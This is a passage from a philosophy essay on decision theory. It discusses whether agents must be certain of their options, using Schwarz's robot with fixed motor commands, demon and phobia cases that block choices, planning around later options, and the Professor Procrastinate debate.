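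This works well for the robot's certainty about which command it *has* chosen, but less well for its certainty that all its commands are available. Schwarz argues that, objectively, there are no situations in which the robot can't realise X2, only situations in which it can't send the signal, because X2 doesn't stand for a real event. That seems too quick, since he accepts that something could prevent the robot from making the choice, and "nothing will prevent me from choosing X2" is an ordinary claim that could be false.

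A better defense is that the robot doesn't need to believe that every command is available. Its algorithm scores each command on a list and selects the one with the highest score. No step uses the premise that all of them are available, so there is no credence for the critic to call too high. This fits Schwarz's remark that the robot can take its commands for granted. But a built-in list can still be wrong, and the robot would then behave just as if it were falsely certain. Whether that matters depends on how often the list is wrong and whether doubting it would have helped, which are the questions the argument's premises raise.

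Another reply would be to weaken the certainty to probability 1, which *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* distinguishes from absolute certainty. If you toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but it remains possible that it won't. Perhaps the robot could likewise give probability 1 to "all my commands are available" without ruling out the alternative. But a possibility with probability zero adds nothing to expected utility, so the robot would still bet its existence on the claim to gain a cent.

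### A useful fiction

Schwarz's robot also has no beliefs about what *causes* its commands. *The Mystery of Agency* explains why with the example of Jack, who can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a chauffeured limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be silly to advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. To prevent this kind of reasoning, the robot's database should contain information about what follows each command but not about what leads to it. The robot then treats its commands as if they came from outside the causal order. It doesn't regard them as random, since its database contains nothing about their origin.

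This helps to separate "I won't" from "I can't." Jack's bank balance explains why he can be almost certain that he won't hire the limousine, but he still could. He turns it down because it is a waste of money. If the robot treated a command as unavailable because it was confident that it wouldn't choose it, it would remove its worst options before comparing them.

Schwarz doesn't think the resulting picture is true. In reality, when the robot "chooses X2", its decision module sends a signal down a wire and updates the database so that X2 becomes certain. Those events have ordinary causes, and the robot has no infallible access to them. But neither we nor the robot could sensibly replace X2 with a description of them, partly because we don't know enough about what goes on inside an agent. Schwarz suspects that the only accurate alternative would be to treat agents as physical systems. That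 approach would be far harder to work with, and he isn't sure how we could use it in our own deliberation. He suggests that going along with the fiction may be the best we can do.

In *Newly published*, a blog post about *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz compares this with his account of perception, which also adds an extra dimension to an agent's space of beliefs. He thinks the extra dimension might explain why conscious experience seems to be something over and above the physical world, and wonders why our choices don't seem that way too. A reader replied that perhaps they do, and that the puzzle of free will is the result.

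### Layers of control

The robot has a single layer of control connecting its beliefs and goals to its wires. Schwarz admits that this severely idealises human beings. When you choose between pizza and pasta in a restaurant, one lower-level process selects the words for your order and another selects the movements of your tongue and lips. You could consider the risk that your muscles will fail, but there is usually no point, because the risk is about the same for both dishes. It might be worth considering if the pasta had a long name that you were afraid of mispronouncing.

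Suppose pasta is worth 8 to you, pizza 6 and going hungry 0. If any order has a 5% chance of failing, the expected value of ordering pasta is 7.6 and that of pizza is 5.7, so you can ignore the risk and still choose correctly. But if there is a 40% chance that the kitchen has run out of pasta, and you won't have time to order again, the expected value of ordering pasta falls to 4.8 and you should order the pizza. When you choose between dishes, then, you need to consider whether you can have the one you choose. Schwarz's argument for being certain about your options applies to the lowest layer, motor commands, which doesn't include options like "have the pasta".

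People often deliberate at the upper layers, where they have to assess what is feasible. The mental representations in *Options as mentalia* belong there. One of the paper's examples is a painter's idea of a picture that nobody has painted yet. A motor command has no content of this kind. The two views needn't conflict, because the paper's abstract describes what people consciously choose among, while Schwarz's commands may never enter consciousness. Holguín and Lederman describe how the layers might connect when someone tries to get rich by investing in plastics, and tries to invest in plastics by pressing a button. Holguín and Lederman see little reason to think such a chain could go on forever, and suggest that it ends in an attempt that the person doesn't make by doing anything else. For Schwarz, it ends in the selection of a command.

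Schwarz extends the model to choices that don't directly move anything, such as deciding to travel to Paris in the summer, picturing a scene or focusing on one's breath. He calls the outputs of all such choices "control states" and gives each its own primitive element. This is a bigger assumption than it was for the robot, because an engineer can count the robot's wires but nobody has a list of the control states in a human brain. It is also less clear that these states stay the same from one choice to the next.

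### The fixed actions of reinforcement learning

Schwarz's design resembles the standard way of representing choices in artificial intelligence. The agent has a *transition model*, which gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the world will move to state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $s$ is a state with a slippery floor and $a$ is the command for moving left, the model might give a moderate probability to the state in which the robot is a little further left. If a wall is in the way, the model gives a high probability to the state in which the robot hasn't moved. The agent can select $a$ in both cases.

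Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, often combines such one-step actions with longer skills. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options (2025)* describes a skill as having an *initiation set* (the states in which the agent can start it), a policy that selects an action at each step, and a rule for when to stop. Researchers in the field call these skills "options", a narrower use of the word than philosophers make. A one-step action is the special case in which the initiation set contains every state, the policy always selects that action, and the skill stops after one step.

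For example, a car's overtaking skill might have an initiation set containing only states where the next lane is clear. If the car's sensors don't cover the whole lane, it may be unable to determine whether it can start to overtake, but it can always send signals to the steering and the brakes. The formalism therefore allows a fixed list of low-level actions and a list of higher-level skills that varies with the circumstances. This shows that Schwarz's arrangement is workable and familiar to engineers. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement is best, since a modeller can treat an action as available in every state just to keep the mathematics simple.

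### Replies, and a rival way to act as if certain

Schwarz's proposal has drawn little direct criticism. PhilArchive lists four works that cite *Objects of Choice*, and none of their abstracts disputes the case for motor commands. One of them, Jacob Rosenthal's *Conditional analyses of options for action* (2023), partly defends the kind of analysis of "can" that Schwarz avoids. Another, Isaacs and Levinstein's paper, offers a different reason for an agent to act as if it were sure of its options.

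Isaacs and Levinstein imagine that John sees $100 on the pavement and bends down to pick it up. His back gives out, and he spends three days in hospital. He thought he could get the money, but he couldn't. They see no principled way for decision theory to allow for doubt about which acts are available, because an agent can't hedge an act. For example, if John is 80% sure that he can bend down, he can't bend 80% of the way and pick up $80.

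Motor commands make that unnecessary, because John can choose the command that normally bends his back and treat the injury as a possible effect. If three days in hospital are as bad for him as losing $2,000, the command is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−2,000) = −$320, and he should leave the money. Isaacs and Levinstein insist that an agent could be unsure of any "normal" action, even pressing a button. But X2 isn't a normal action, so their point doesn't count directly against Schwarz.

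Their own proposal is a "self-confident" decision theory, which evaluates each act using the agent's credences *conditional on* her actual credences, utilities and available acts, even if she is unsure what those are. Suppose a diner thinks there is a 90% chance that the kitchen has only soup and fish, in which case the soup is worth 10 and the fish 5. If the kitchen also has oysters, it is a fish restaurant with bad soup, so the soup is worth 0 and the fish still 5. The soup has an expected utility of 9 and the fish 5, so she should have the soup according to ordinary expected utility theory. But if oysters are in fact available, a self-confident agent chooses the fish, although she still doubts that there are any.

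Isaacs and Levinstein apply this to a robot called Hal. Hal's builders can't make him certain about which acts are available to him, but they can give him any decision function they like, so they should program him to act as if he were certain. Unlike Schwarz's robot, Hal is still uncertain about which acts are available, but he ignores this uncertainty when deciding.

Hal's program can use the true list of available acts only if it has access to that list. If the list includes "eat oysters", the program needs information about whether there are oysters in the kitchen, which Hal may have no way of finding out. If the list contains only motor commands, it can be written into the program. The self-confident rule is therefore easiest to build into the kind of robot Schwarz describes, although that kind of robot has the least need for the rule.

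## When the choice itself may be blocked

Schwarz's robot can take its motor commands as given because most obstacles, such as a wall or a cut wire, matter only after it has chosen a command. It can treat uncertainty about these obstacles as uncertainty about what the command will do. But something might also stop the robot, or a person, before the choice is complete.

Philosophers usually study such obstacles with a type of example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. In his story, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and will step in if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the killing even though he couldn't have done otherwise. The story also raises a problem about options, because Black's presence seems to remove one of Jones's even though Jones doesn't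 know Black is there.

### Obstacles the agent doesn't know about

Hedden requires that an agent be able to take each of her options, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. A hidden intervener seems to make it impossible to meet both requirements. Hedden replied in 2012 that someone in Jones's position can't properly exercise her rational capacities, so the demands of rationality don't apply to her.

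Koon argues that they do. He imagines that he has some savings and can decide to invest them wisely, to buy a dozen lottery tickets or to jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel cares about his health but not his finances. If she foresees that he is about to decide to jump, she will alter his brain activity so that he chooses between the other two. He doesn't want to die, but he likes gambling, so he buys the tickets and loses his money. On Hedden's view he is beyond criticism because the angel was ready to intervene. But he obviously should have invested the money, which the angel would have let him do.

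Hedden later narrowed his reply. According to Koon, Hedden now holds that the demands of rationality lapse only if the intervener would block the option that looks best to the agent. She can't take that option, so it isn't true that she ought to. It also isn't true that she ought to take the best of the others, since something better seems to be open to her. Koon answers by replacing the angel with an imp who frustrates all his attempts at self-improvement and would stop him from deciding to invest. He would be badly irrational if he then jumped into the woodchipper instead of buying lottery tickets, but Hedden's revised view doesn't allow us to say so.

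On Koon's view, an intervener removes only the options that would trigger an intervention, and the agent ought to take the best of the rest. Koon admits that this is sometimes too lenient. If the agent buys the tickets while wrongly believing that he could have invested, he has done the best he could, but he seems to deserve criticism. Hedden's view is even more lenient, because it would excuse the agent whatever he did. Koon suggests that we might blame people for choices even when they could have done no better, but then we would sometimes have to blame someone who did exactly what she ought to do.

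Schwarz is inclined to agree with Hedden that decision theory doesn't apply when a demon would block a decision. But he thinks such cases refute Hedden's claim that an agent's mind determines which decisions she can make. Hedden grants that the agent can't make the decision in these cases, even if she believes she can.

### The duplicate who is about to die

Koon also has a more general argument, which concerns an agent's possible duplicates instead of the agent herself.

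1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who ceases to exist immediately afterwards.
2. Such a duplicate can't exercise any of the options she appears to have at that moment.
3. If she can't exercise any of them, she has no options at that moment.
4. So any agent at any moment could have a mental duplicate with no options.
5. If an agent could have a mental duplicate with no options, she has no options either.
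6. So nobody ever has any options.

The first premise requires only that the duplicate be possible. For example, a bus that the duplicate hasn't seen may be about to hit her. The second premise is true because even deciding takes time, though Koon makes an exception to this for godlike beings and time travellers. The third premise follows from the requirement that an agent be able to take her options, and the fifth from the requirement that her options depend only on her mind.

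People do have options, so Koon concludes that one of these requirements is false. He keeps the one about ability because, without it, we could be at fault for not curing cancer last Tuesday, and anyone who died unexpectedly would deserve blame for not carrying out her best option after her death. He therefore rejects the requirement that options depend only on the mind. Nothing we do at an instant can change the world at that same instant, so what we can do always depends partly on the future, and no state of mind guarantees that we will have a future.

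Hedden could limit the claim that options depend only on the mind to *agents who live long enough to choose*. Schwarz says something similar about certainty. An agent who is still deliberating needn't be sure that she will exist when she finishes, as long as she is sure what she can choose if she does exist and can still make choices. This restriction would handle the bus case and make little practical difference. If the bus will hit her whatever she is about to choose, it doesn't affect which option is best, just as the chance of being switched off didn't affect the robot's ranking of its commands.

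The retreat doesn't help with the guardian angel. She leaves Koon alive and able to choose, and removes only one of his options. A duplicate of Koon with no angel would have all three options. The woodchipper story is therefore harder for Hedden to answer than the argument about death, although its conclusion is less dramatic.

### Options an agent can be wrong about

Koon thinks Hedden's requirements come from a wish for options to be *transparent*, which means that an agent's beliefs about her options always match the options she has. Transparency requires both self-intimation (if something is an option for her, she believes that it is) and infallibility (if she believes that something is an option for her, it is).

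If options were transparent, two people with the same beliefs would have to have the same options. Suppose Jane had an option that her mental duplicate lacked. Either both would believe they had it, and the duplicate would be wrong, or neither would, and Jane would have an option she didn't know about. Koon uses this to reinterpret Hedden's story of Jane and Twin Jane, only one of whom can cross her creek. Because Twin Jane believes she can cross, it seems wrong to tell her that she ought to go home. This would seem just as wrong if Jane had never existed, so the problem comes from Twin Jane's false belief, not from the difference between the twins.

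But if an agent must be able to take her options, they can't be transparent, because she can always be wrong about whether she will live for another second. Isaacs and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion from Timothy Williamson's work on knowledge. Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if an agent can know that it holds whenever it does, and he argues that only trivial conditions are luminous. Isaacs and Levinstein add that even someone who knew her own beliefs and desires perfectly would probably not know exactly which acts were available to her.

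Someone who thinks our options are decisions could make a weaker claim, that people are wrong less often about which decisions they can make than about which acts they can perform. Koon replies that people are wrong about simple bodily movements no more often than about decisions, and that we may often know better which movements we can make than which decisions. This is true of some decisions. A smoker can be surer that she can lift her hand than that she can decide to give up smoking. But the fair comparison is between lifting her hand and deciding to lift it. Anything that stopped her from deciding to lift it would also stop her from lifting it deliberately, while paralysis would stop only the movement.

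Koon proposes that options are "exhaustive combinations of atomic movements." An atomic movement is a precise way for the agent to use, over a short interval, one of the smallest parts of her body or mind that she consciously controls, typically a muscle or mental faculty. An option combines one atomic movement for every part she controls. She must be able to perform the whole combination, since she might be able to make each of two movements but not both at once. If she can't choose between moving her hand six micrometres and moving it seven, these aren't different options. She gets a new set of options as soon as she is able to change any part of what she is doing.

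This makes options mutually exclusive and very numerous. Setting off for Damascus with the left foot is a different option from setting off with the right. Koon accepts this, partly because a theory of decisions would need just as many. He rejects merging options with the same expected utility, because very different acts can have equal value. For example, he could save five dogs by volunteering at the pound, or by working overtime and giving the money to an animal charity.

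The proposal clearly describes what an agent can do, but it doesn't give her a list of options she could use to choose. It describes the experienced marksman's options by the exact state of each muscle, which he doesn't know. If a prize were offered for one precise combination, he would again count as irrational for failing to win it. The proposal also brings back the problem of the man who dreads paralysis. If he contracts the muscles that raise his arms, he isn't paralysed, so the calculation counts that in favour of raising them. Koon would prefer to add the condition that the agent's evidence should lead her to believe she can perform the combination, but if she believes this without being certain, the calculation still leaves out the danger of failing.

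### A danger that vanishes from the calculation

An agent can take account of an angel or an imp only if she suspects that one is there, and then she seems to have good reason to. Schwarz describes the resulting puzzle in a footnote to *Objects of Choice* and calls it "more worrying" than the case of a hidden demon.

Suppose a hiker at a junction thinks a demon may be monitoring her brain. If he is there, he will strike her down as soon as he detects that she is about to decide to go left. He will leave her alone if she goes right. Say going left is worth 10 to her, going right 6 and being struck down −100, and her credence that the demon is there is 0.3.

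She obviously shouldn't risk it for the sake of the slightly better path. But if she succeeds in *deciding* to go left, there is no demon, because he would have prevented the decision. The expected utility of deciding to go left is therefore

$$10 \times P(\text{no demon} \mid \text{decide left}) - 100 \times P(\text{struck} \mid \text{decide left}) = 10 \times 1 - 100 \times 0 = 10$$

This is higher than the 6 for going right. Causal decision theory gives the same result, because she is also certain that she *wouldn't* be struck down if she decided to go left. The figure is very different if we evaluate her being disposed to go left, meaning that she will decide to go left unless something stops her.

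| | No demon (0.7) | Demon (0.3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to go left | 10 | impossible | 10 |
| Be disposed to go left | 10 | −100 | −23 |
| Decide to go right | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With these values, she should go right if her credence in the demon is above about 3.6%, since 10 − 110 × 0.036 is roughly 6. The first row would score 10 even if her credence were 99%.

The cell marked "impossible" has no score, like the cell that the bus strike left blank in the passenger's decision table. This time she can't fill it by evaluating the decision instead of the act, since she is already evaluating the decision. Mullen points out how arbitrary the result is. If the demon struck just *after* she decided to go left, everyone would agree that the danger counted, and the decision would score −23. It is strange that the danger should stop counting because he strikes a moment earlier.

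### Trying to choose

Schwarz argues that the hiker can't avoid the problem by evaluating *trying* to choose left, because a demon could block the trying too, and each further layer of trying in the same way. His case for a fixed list of commands rests on the same regress. He concludes that it isn't clear what an agent who suspects its choices may be blocked should do.

The regress does show that no inner act is safe from every possible demon. If the hiker's demon strikes after she has tried to choose left, trying scores −23, which is correct. If he strikes before she can try, trying scores 10, which again leaves out the danger. Mullen makes the same point about willing, which some philosophers place before deciding, and concludes that adding more inner acts won't solve the problem.

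But the regress doesn't show that the hiker's suspicion is useless to her. She should go right, because the demon threatens only one of her choices. If he would strike her down whatever she was about to choose, she could ignore him for the same reason the robot can ignore the possibility that it is off. Doubt about whether she can choose an option is useful when the consequences of being stopped differ between options. The claim that such doubt gives no usable guidance is therefore the weakest step in the case for a fixed list.

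A robot could use it with a small change to its program. The software fault crashes the processor just before the robot can choose the command X2. A robot that records only its choices will never connect X2 with the crashes, but if it also records its scores, it can learn that a crash follows whenever X2 scores highest. Its designers could then let it estimate what would happen if each command scored highest, and choose on that basis. Scoring highest would essentially take over the role of the choice, and the crash would be one of its effects. This works only if the fault doesn't also interfere with the estimates.

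Schwarz mentions another way out, which is to suppose that willings are instantaneous and uncaused, though he doesn't believe that real choices are like this. A demon could not foresee an uncaused willing, so an agent who thought of her options in this way might rule out a demon blocking them. She would also be exempt from Koon's premise that nobody can act in an instant. But Schwarz's robot only represents its commands *as if* they had no causes, and a demon could still foresee them. The robot could not record this danger, because its database contains nothing about what leads to a command.

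### Setting the cases aside

Schwarz's other response is to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. He begins with a demon the hiker doesn't know about. Going right is the only decision she can make, but if she is rational and has good reason to go left, we should predict that the demon will strike her down, not that she will go right. To predict this, we have to include going left among her options.

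Schwarz then imagines a demon who swaps an agent's decisions. If she is about to decide to go right, the demon makes her decide to go left, and vice versa. She has good reason to go left, so the demon makes her decide to go right, which has the lower expected utility. Schwarz would rather exclude such cases than give up the principle that rational agents choose the option with the highest expected utility. He acknowledges that this saves his condition on ability only by setting aside possible counterexamples, and that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect a demon.

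This last exclusion, taken literally, would cover a great many people. Schwarz suggests that nobody can be completely sure that no demon is watching. Isaacs and Levinstein warn that if decision theory did not apply to agents who are uncertain about their credences, utilities or available acts, it would not apply to any decision an ordinary person has ever made. The exclusion does little harm when an agent's suspicion of a demon is very weak. If the hiker's credence in the demon is one in a million, leaving him out changes the score for left by only about 0.0001. But if her credence is 0.3, she needs advice, and the right advice is obvious.

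### Evaluating what the agent would have decided

Mullen tries to supply that advice. He argues that Brenda, the hiker who suspects that Black may strike her down at the creek, must have something like fording among her options, even though she should go home. Suppose Cathy is in the same situation but wants to continue her hike so badly that she should take the risk. Then she must have an option of this kind. The two women differ only in how much they want to cross, which shouldn't affect what their options are. So Brenda has the option too.

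One candidate is the proposition "Brenda fords the creek or Black strikes her down," which includes the danger. But it fails for his second hiker, whom Black might also strike down just before she decides to go home. Her fording option would then include cases in which Black struck her down because she was about to go home.

The counterfactual that Mullen puts in place of a doubtful decision is meant to avoid this. It is the proposition that *if she were able to make that decision, she would make it*. For the hiker at the junction, this is "if she were able to decide to go left, she would decide to go left." It is true if she goes left. It is also true if the demon strikes her down as she is about to decide to go left, because without him she would have made the decision. If she goes right, it is false. Its expected utility is

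$$10 \times P(\text{no demon} \mid C) - 100 \times P(\text{struck} \mid C)$$

where $C$ is the counterfactual. If her leaning towards the left tells her nothing about whether the demon is there, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the result is −23. The counterfactual also works for the second hiker, because it distinguishes Black's striking as she is about to ford from his striking as she is about to go home.

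As Mullen notes, the agent's credence that she can make the decision doesn't alone determine these probabilities. If the hiker thought the demon had come to this junction because he expected her to lean left, her leaning left would make his presence more likely. For Brenda, being struck down is five times as bad as continuing the hike is good, so she should go home unless she thinks she is more than five times as likely to ford the creek as to be struck down.

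Mullen says a demon could not block the counterfactual in the way that it could block a willing. A willing is an event in the process that leads to fording the creek, and we can always imagine a demon who strikes just before it. The counterfactual isn't an event, so there is no moment just before it.

It is less clear what it means to *choose* a counterfactual. According to Mullen, the hiker makes hers true by deciding to go left. If the demon strikes first, it is still true, but not because of anything she did. She therefore can't be certain that she can make it true, and Mullen drops the certainty requirement for these cases. He requires only that she go as far towards the best option as her abilities allow, which is supposed to keep the theory from requiring the impossible. But suppose going left is worth 1,000. The counterfactual then scores 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 100 = 670, so she should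 choose it. If the demon is there, it is hard to see what part of the counterfactual she could make true before he strikes.

It may be better to use the counterfactual to score the decision to go left, rather than to replace that decision as an option. The hiker would still choose between deciding to go left and deciding to go right, but she would rate going left at −23. The calculation would include her doubt about availability, and nobody would have to explain how to choose a counterfactual. Like Pollock's formula for unavailable acts, this approach abandons the standard rule that an option's score is its expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it.

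### Using the true list

Isaacs and Levinstein would give the hiker different advice. Their self-confident decision theory takes as given the acts that are in fact available to her. If the demon is there, she can't decide to go left, so she should go right. If he isn't, she can decide to go left, and she should. An agent who always followed this advice would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, compared with 6 for always going right.

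But the hiker doesn't know which of these situations she is in. If she guesses that there is no demon, because that is more likely, and leans left, she can expect −23. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that their theory is sometimes hard to follow, but argue that the standard theory has no advantage here because it has "virtually no hope" of guiding an agent who is uncertain about her available acts. Even if they are right about the standard theory, the hiker can follow the advice "Go right" without knowing whether the demon exists.

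If the demon merely prevented the decision to go left and let her carry on, she could get the 8.8 without knowing in advance whether she would be stopped. She could try to decide to go left, and go right if she couldn't. The rule of using the true list would then require no prior knowledge of the list, because she would discover what was on it by trying. But being stopped carries a penalty of −100, so she has to estimate the risk beforehand.

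### Phobias

Mullen replies to the complaint that Black is far-fetched by pointing out that phobias, addictions and indecisiveness might play the same role. If Brenda is afraid of water, she may be unable to decide to ford the creek. Someone may likewise be unable to decide to torture a kitten because she finds it morally grotesque.

Since Keith Lehrer discussed phobias in 1968, many philosophers have held that a person with a severe fear of spiders can't even will to touch one. She may be unsure whether her fear is that severe, and then she doesn't know what she can will. Schwarz isn't convinced that phobias remove options. He thinks they work like other fears, by making an act so unattractive that the person avoids it. On his account, she can will to touch the spider but doesn't want to. He cites Bryan Caplan and Maria Alvarez for similar accounts of compulsive behaviour.

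The two views lead to different calculations. Suppose the host of a show invites an audience member on stage to hold a tarantula. Holding it without fear would be worth 10 to her, and staying in her seat is worth 0. She has never been near a large spider, and her credence that she has a severe phobia is 0.3.

If a phobia would make holding the spider terrifying but still possible, holding it with a phobia might be worth −50. Deciding to hold it then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, so she should decline. The ordinary calculation works here because she is unsure only about how bad the experience would be. But suppose a phobia would make her freeze in front of the audience before she could decide, which would be worth −40. Given that she decides to hold the spider, she has no phobia, so the decision has an expected value of 10 and the calculation leaves out the risk of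 freezing.

Schwarz counts a decision as available if different beliefs and desires would lead to it, so which view fits a person depends on what she would decide if hers were different. If she would touch the spider to save her child, she could have touched it all along. Many phobias are probably like this, since people who are afraid of flying do sometimes board a plane when they have a strong enough reason. But panic might interrupt someone's thinking before she reaches a decision, however much she wants to go through with it, and then her fear would work more like Black. The same person could have a mild fear she can overcome and a severe one she can't.

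Mullen's counterfactuals work less well for phobias than for demons. If Brenda goes home, removing Black wouldn't change her decision, because her beliefs and desires would stay the same. But a hiker who goes home because she is afraid of water might, without that fear, have decided to ford the creek. "If she were able to decide to ford the creek, she would" could then be true even though she went home. The options of fording and going home would overlap, and the score for fording would include cases in which she went home safely.

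In everyday cases, it is often easier to evaluate an earlier choice. The woman in the audience can decide whether to walk onto the stage before any spider is near her. Freezing once she got there would be an effect of that decision, so walking onto the stage scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5. She should stay in her seat, and she can work this out without knowing whether she could decide to hold the spider.

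## Options at a later time

The woman in the audience can be sure that she can walk onto the stage but unsure what she will be able to decide once she is there. Several earlier examples also concerned what an agent would be able to do later. The offer about wiggling a paralysed finger allowed ten minutes for the finger to recover. The commander had an aircraft when he made his plan, but the enemy might destroy it before he could use it.

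### Deciding before acting

Pollock argues that all decisions are like this, because nobody can decide whether to do something *now*. At this instant you are either already doing it or not doing it, so it is too late to decide. Some time must therefore pass before you act, and the world can change in that time. So Pollock thinks you can never be absolutely certain that you will be able even to try.

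Schwarz requires much less certainty. He holds that an agent need only be sure of what it can will now, and of what it can will later if it survives and can still choose. So a robot planning at noon what to do at 12:05 can doubt that it will still be running then.

These claims are compatible. Pollock is concerned with what can go wrong between a decision and an act, and Schwarz's robot treats all of that as an effect of the command it chose. But if its present choice could shut it down, for example because raising its arm might drain the battery, the robot must compare futures in which it can still choose with futures in which it can't. Most of people's plans also involve options, such as buses and hotel rooms, that can become available or unavailable while the people survive.

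### What it is worth to see which options are open

Suppose a cyclist will reach a village with three inns tomorrow evening. A night at the first is worth 10 to her, at the second 6, and at the third 1, while sleeping outdoors is worth 0. Each inn has a 50% chance of having a free room, independently of the others. If she can telephone all three when she arrives, she will take the best free room.

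| Which inns have room | Probability | Value of her best choice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best inn | 1/2 | 10 | 5 |
| The second inn but not the best | 1/4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Only the third inn | 1/8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| None | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The village is worth 6.625 to her. But suppose she can't telephone, and the inns are so far apart that she can try only one before dark. She should then head for the best inn, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Let $V_i$ be what she would get from inn $i$, which is 0 if the inn is full. The two results differ because she takes the average and the maximum in a different order:

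$$E\big[\max_i V_i\big] = 6.625 \qquad\qquad \max_i E[V_i] = 5$$

This can change what she should do today. If a friend along the way offers her a bed worth 6, she should ride on if she will be able to telephone, and stop if she won't. If she assumed that every inn would have room, she would value the village at 10 and turn down even a bed worth 9.

She also needs to know how the inns' vacancies are related, as well as each inn's separate chance of having room. If a festival fills either all three inns or none, telephoning gains her nothing and the village is worth 5. If the second inn has room exactly when the best one is full, the village is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

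None of this requires her to be uncertain about her present options, since she knows she can ride on or stop. Her doubt about the rooms is about what will happen if she rides on. Schwarz's robot could make the same calculation with a fixed list of commands, as long as it considered which rooms it would be able to get after each command.

### Not knowing what one will choose

The figure of 6.625 also assumes that the cyclist will take the best room she can get. Suppose the best inn is at the top of a steep hill, and she knows that by evening she will be too lazy to climb it, even if a room is available there. The village is then worth only 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. If sending her luggage ahead to that inn would make her go there, she would do better to send it. That plan is worth 5, even though she would lose the chance to try the other inns. So keeping her options open is worth more than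 committing herself only if she can rely on herself to choose well among them.

Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is *epistemic* if the agent lacks knowledge, and *agentive* if she hasn't yet made up her mind. Before a teacher decides a student's grade, the student's uncertainty about it is epistemic and the teacher's is agentive. If an agent fully controls her later actions, she can treat a series of choices as a single decision and then follow her plan. If she doesn't, she should predict her later actions as she would predict another person's. Often she doesn't know whether she has this control. For example, she may not know whether she can open a box of chocolates and eat just one.

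Hansson's main example is someone who has decided to go to the gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a card for the whole year. Suppose the card costs £600 and a single visit £10. If she keeps to her plan, 104 single visits would cost £1,040, so the card saves her £440. If she gives up after ten visits, the card costs her £500 more than single visits would have. She should buy it only if she is more than about 53% likely to keep going. Someone confident of her control would buy it, but the consumer adviser in Hansson's example says that most beginners don't keep to their plans.

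The gymgoer can use a probability to represent partial control over her later visits, rather than treating them as entirely up to her or entirely out of her control. She can also allow for the possibility that owning the card would make her go more often. Assigning a probability is harder when her prediction affects what she does. In another of Hansson's cases, Pat wants to be faithful to her partner but is drinking with a man in a bar. She tells herself that she can't control herself in such situations and that it is pointless to try, and she is unfaithful. If she had thought she could resist, she might have tried harder. In such a case, the probability that she will give in may not be fixed before she decides how hard to try.

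Too much confidence can be just as bad. Hansson imagines a secret agent who resolves never to talk under torture and therefore volunteers for a dangerous mission, although she knows more secrets than her colleagues. He suggests that an adviser should choose whichever view of how much control a person has is likely to have the best results. For example, a doctor might tell a smoker that she can stop if she tries hard. If she fails, the doctor might then look for ways to change her circumstances instead of blaming her. This is hard to do for yourself, since you usually can't adopt a belief just because it would be useful.

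Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, holds that you can predict your own choice and still make it. You may be certain that you will marry your partner and still have to decide to. You may even decide to become a whistle-blower partly because you are confident that your resolve will hold. So using predictions about your later choices when you plan isn't in itself a mistake. She thinks the problem arises when you predict that you will do something other than what you now think you should do.

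### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example of such a conflict is Professor Procrastinate, whom Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), he has to decide whether to review a paper that a graduate student will present when she applies for jobs. If he agrees and writes the review, she will get a first-rate offer. If he declines, she will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. If he agrees but doesn't write it, she will get no offer. He can write it, but if he agrees, he will freely put it off and never do it.

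"Actualists" hold that he should decline, because things would actually turn out better if he declined than if he agreed. "Possibilists" hold that he should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action he *could* carry out. But if he follows possibilism, the student ends up with nothing. Actualism seems to let him escape an obligation just by being lazy. It can also imply that people should do much worse things. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody, but actualism implies that he should kill one person today.

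Douglas Portmore's answer depends on what Procrastinate can now make sure of. On his view, a course of action is an option for an agent now only if it is "scrupulously securable", which means, roughly, that she would carry it out if she now had certain intentions and attitudes that she is able, and permitted, to have. If Procrastinate would write the review provided he firmly decided to today, then agreeing and writing it is an option, and he should agree. If he would put it off whatever he decided today, it isn't an option now and he should decline, even though he will be free to write it when the time comes.

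Jacob Ross objects that what an agent can secure changes over time. In his example, Sally is a good person now, but Satanists will kidnap and corrupt her. Whatever she intends now, the best she can secure is that in five years she will kill only one person. When the day comes, she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. So Portmore's view now permits her to kill one person on that day, but will forbid it once the day arrives. Portmore's defenders can reply that she should plan around later choices she can't control now, just as she would plan around someone else's.

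Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, thinks that actualism and possibilism both have absurd consequences because our ordinary view of agency is inconsistent. We treat our vices as part of the situation we face, since they affect what will happen, but we also hold that we are free to act against them. Another response distinguishes two senses of "ought." Cohen defends one such view, hybridism, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. In the practical sense, as Timmerman explains it, an agent's failings affect what she ought to do, and sometimes she ought to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later.

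To calculate expected utility, the professor needs only his credence that he will write the review if he agrees to. Suppose a first-rate offer is worth 10, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. He should agree only if that credence is above 0.6, and since he is almost sure that he won't write the review, he should decline. Hieronymi also thinks that declining would be better than agreeing and hoping for the best. This doesn't settle whether he has met his obligations. He still shouldn't represent the review as unavailable, because he would then have no reason to look for ways of getting himself to write it, such as betting a colleague that he will finish on time.

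### An agent that always expects another turn

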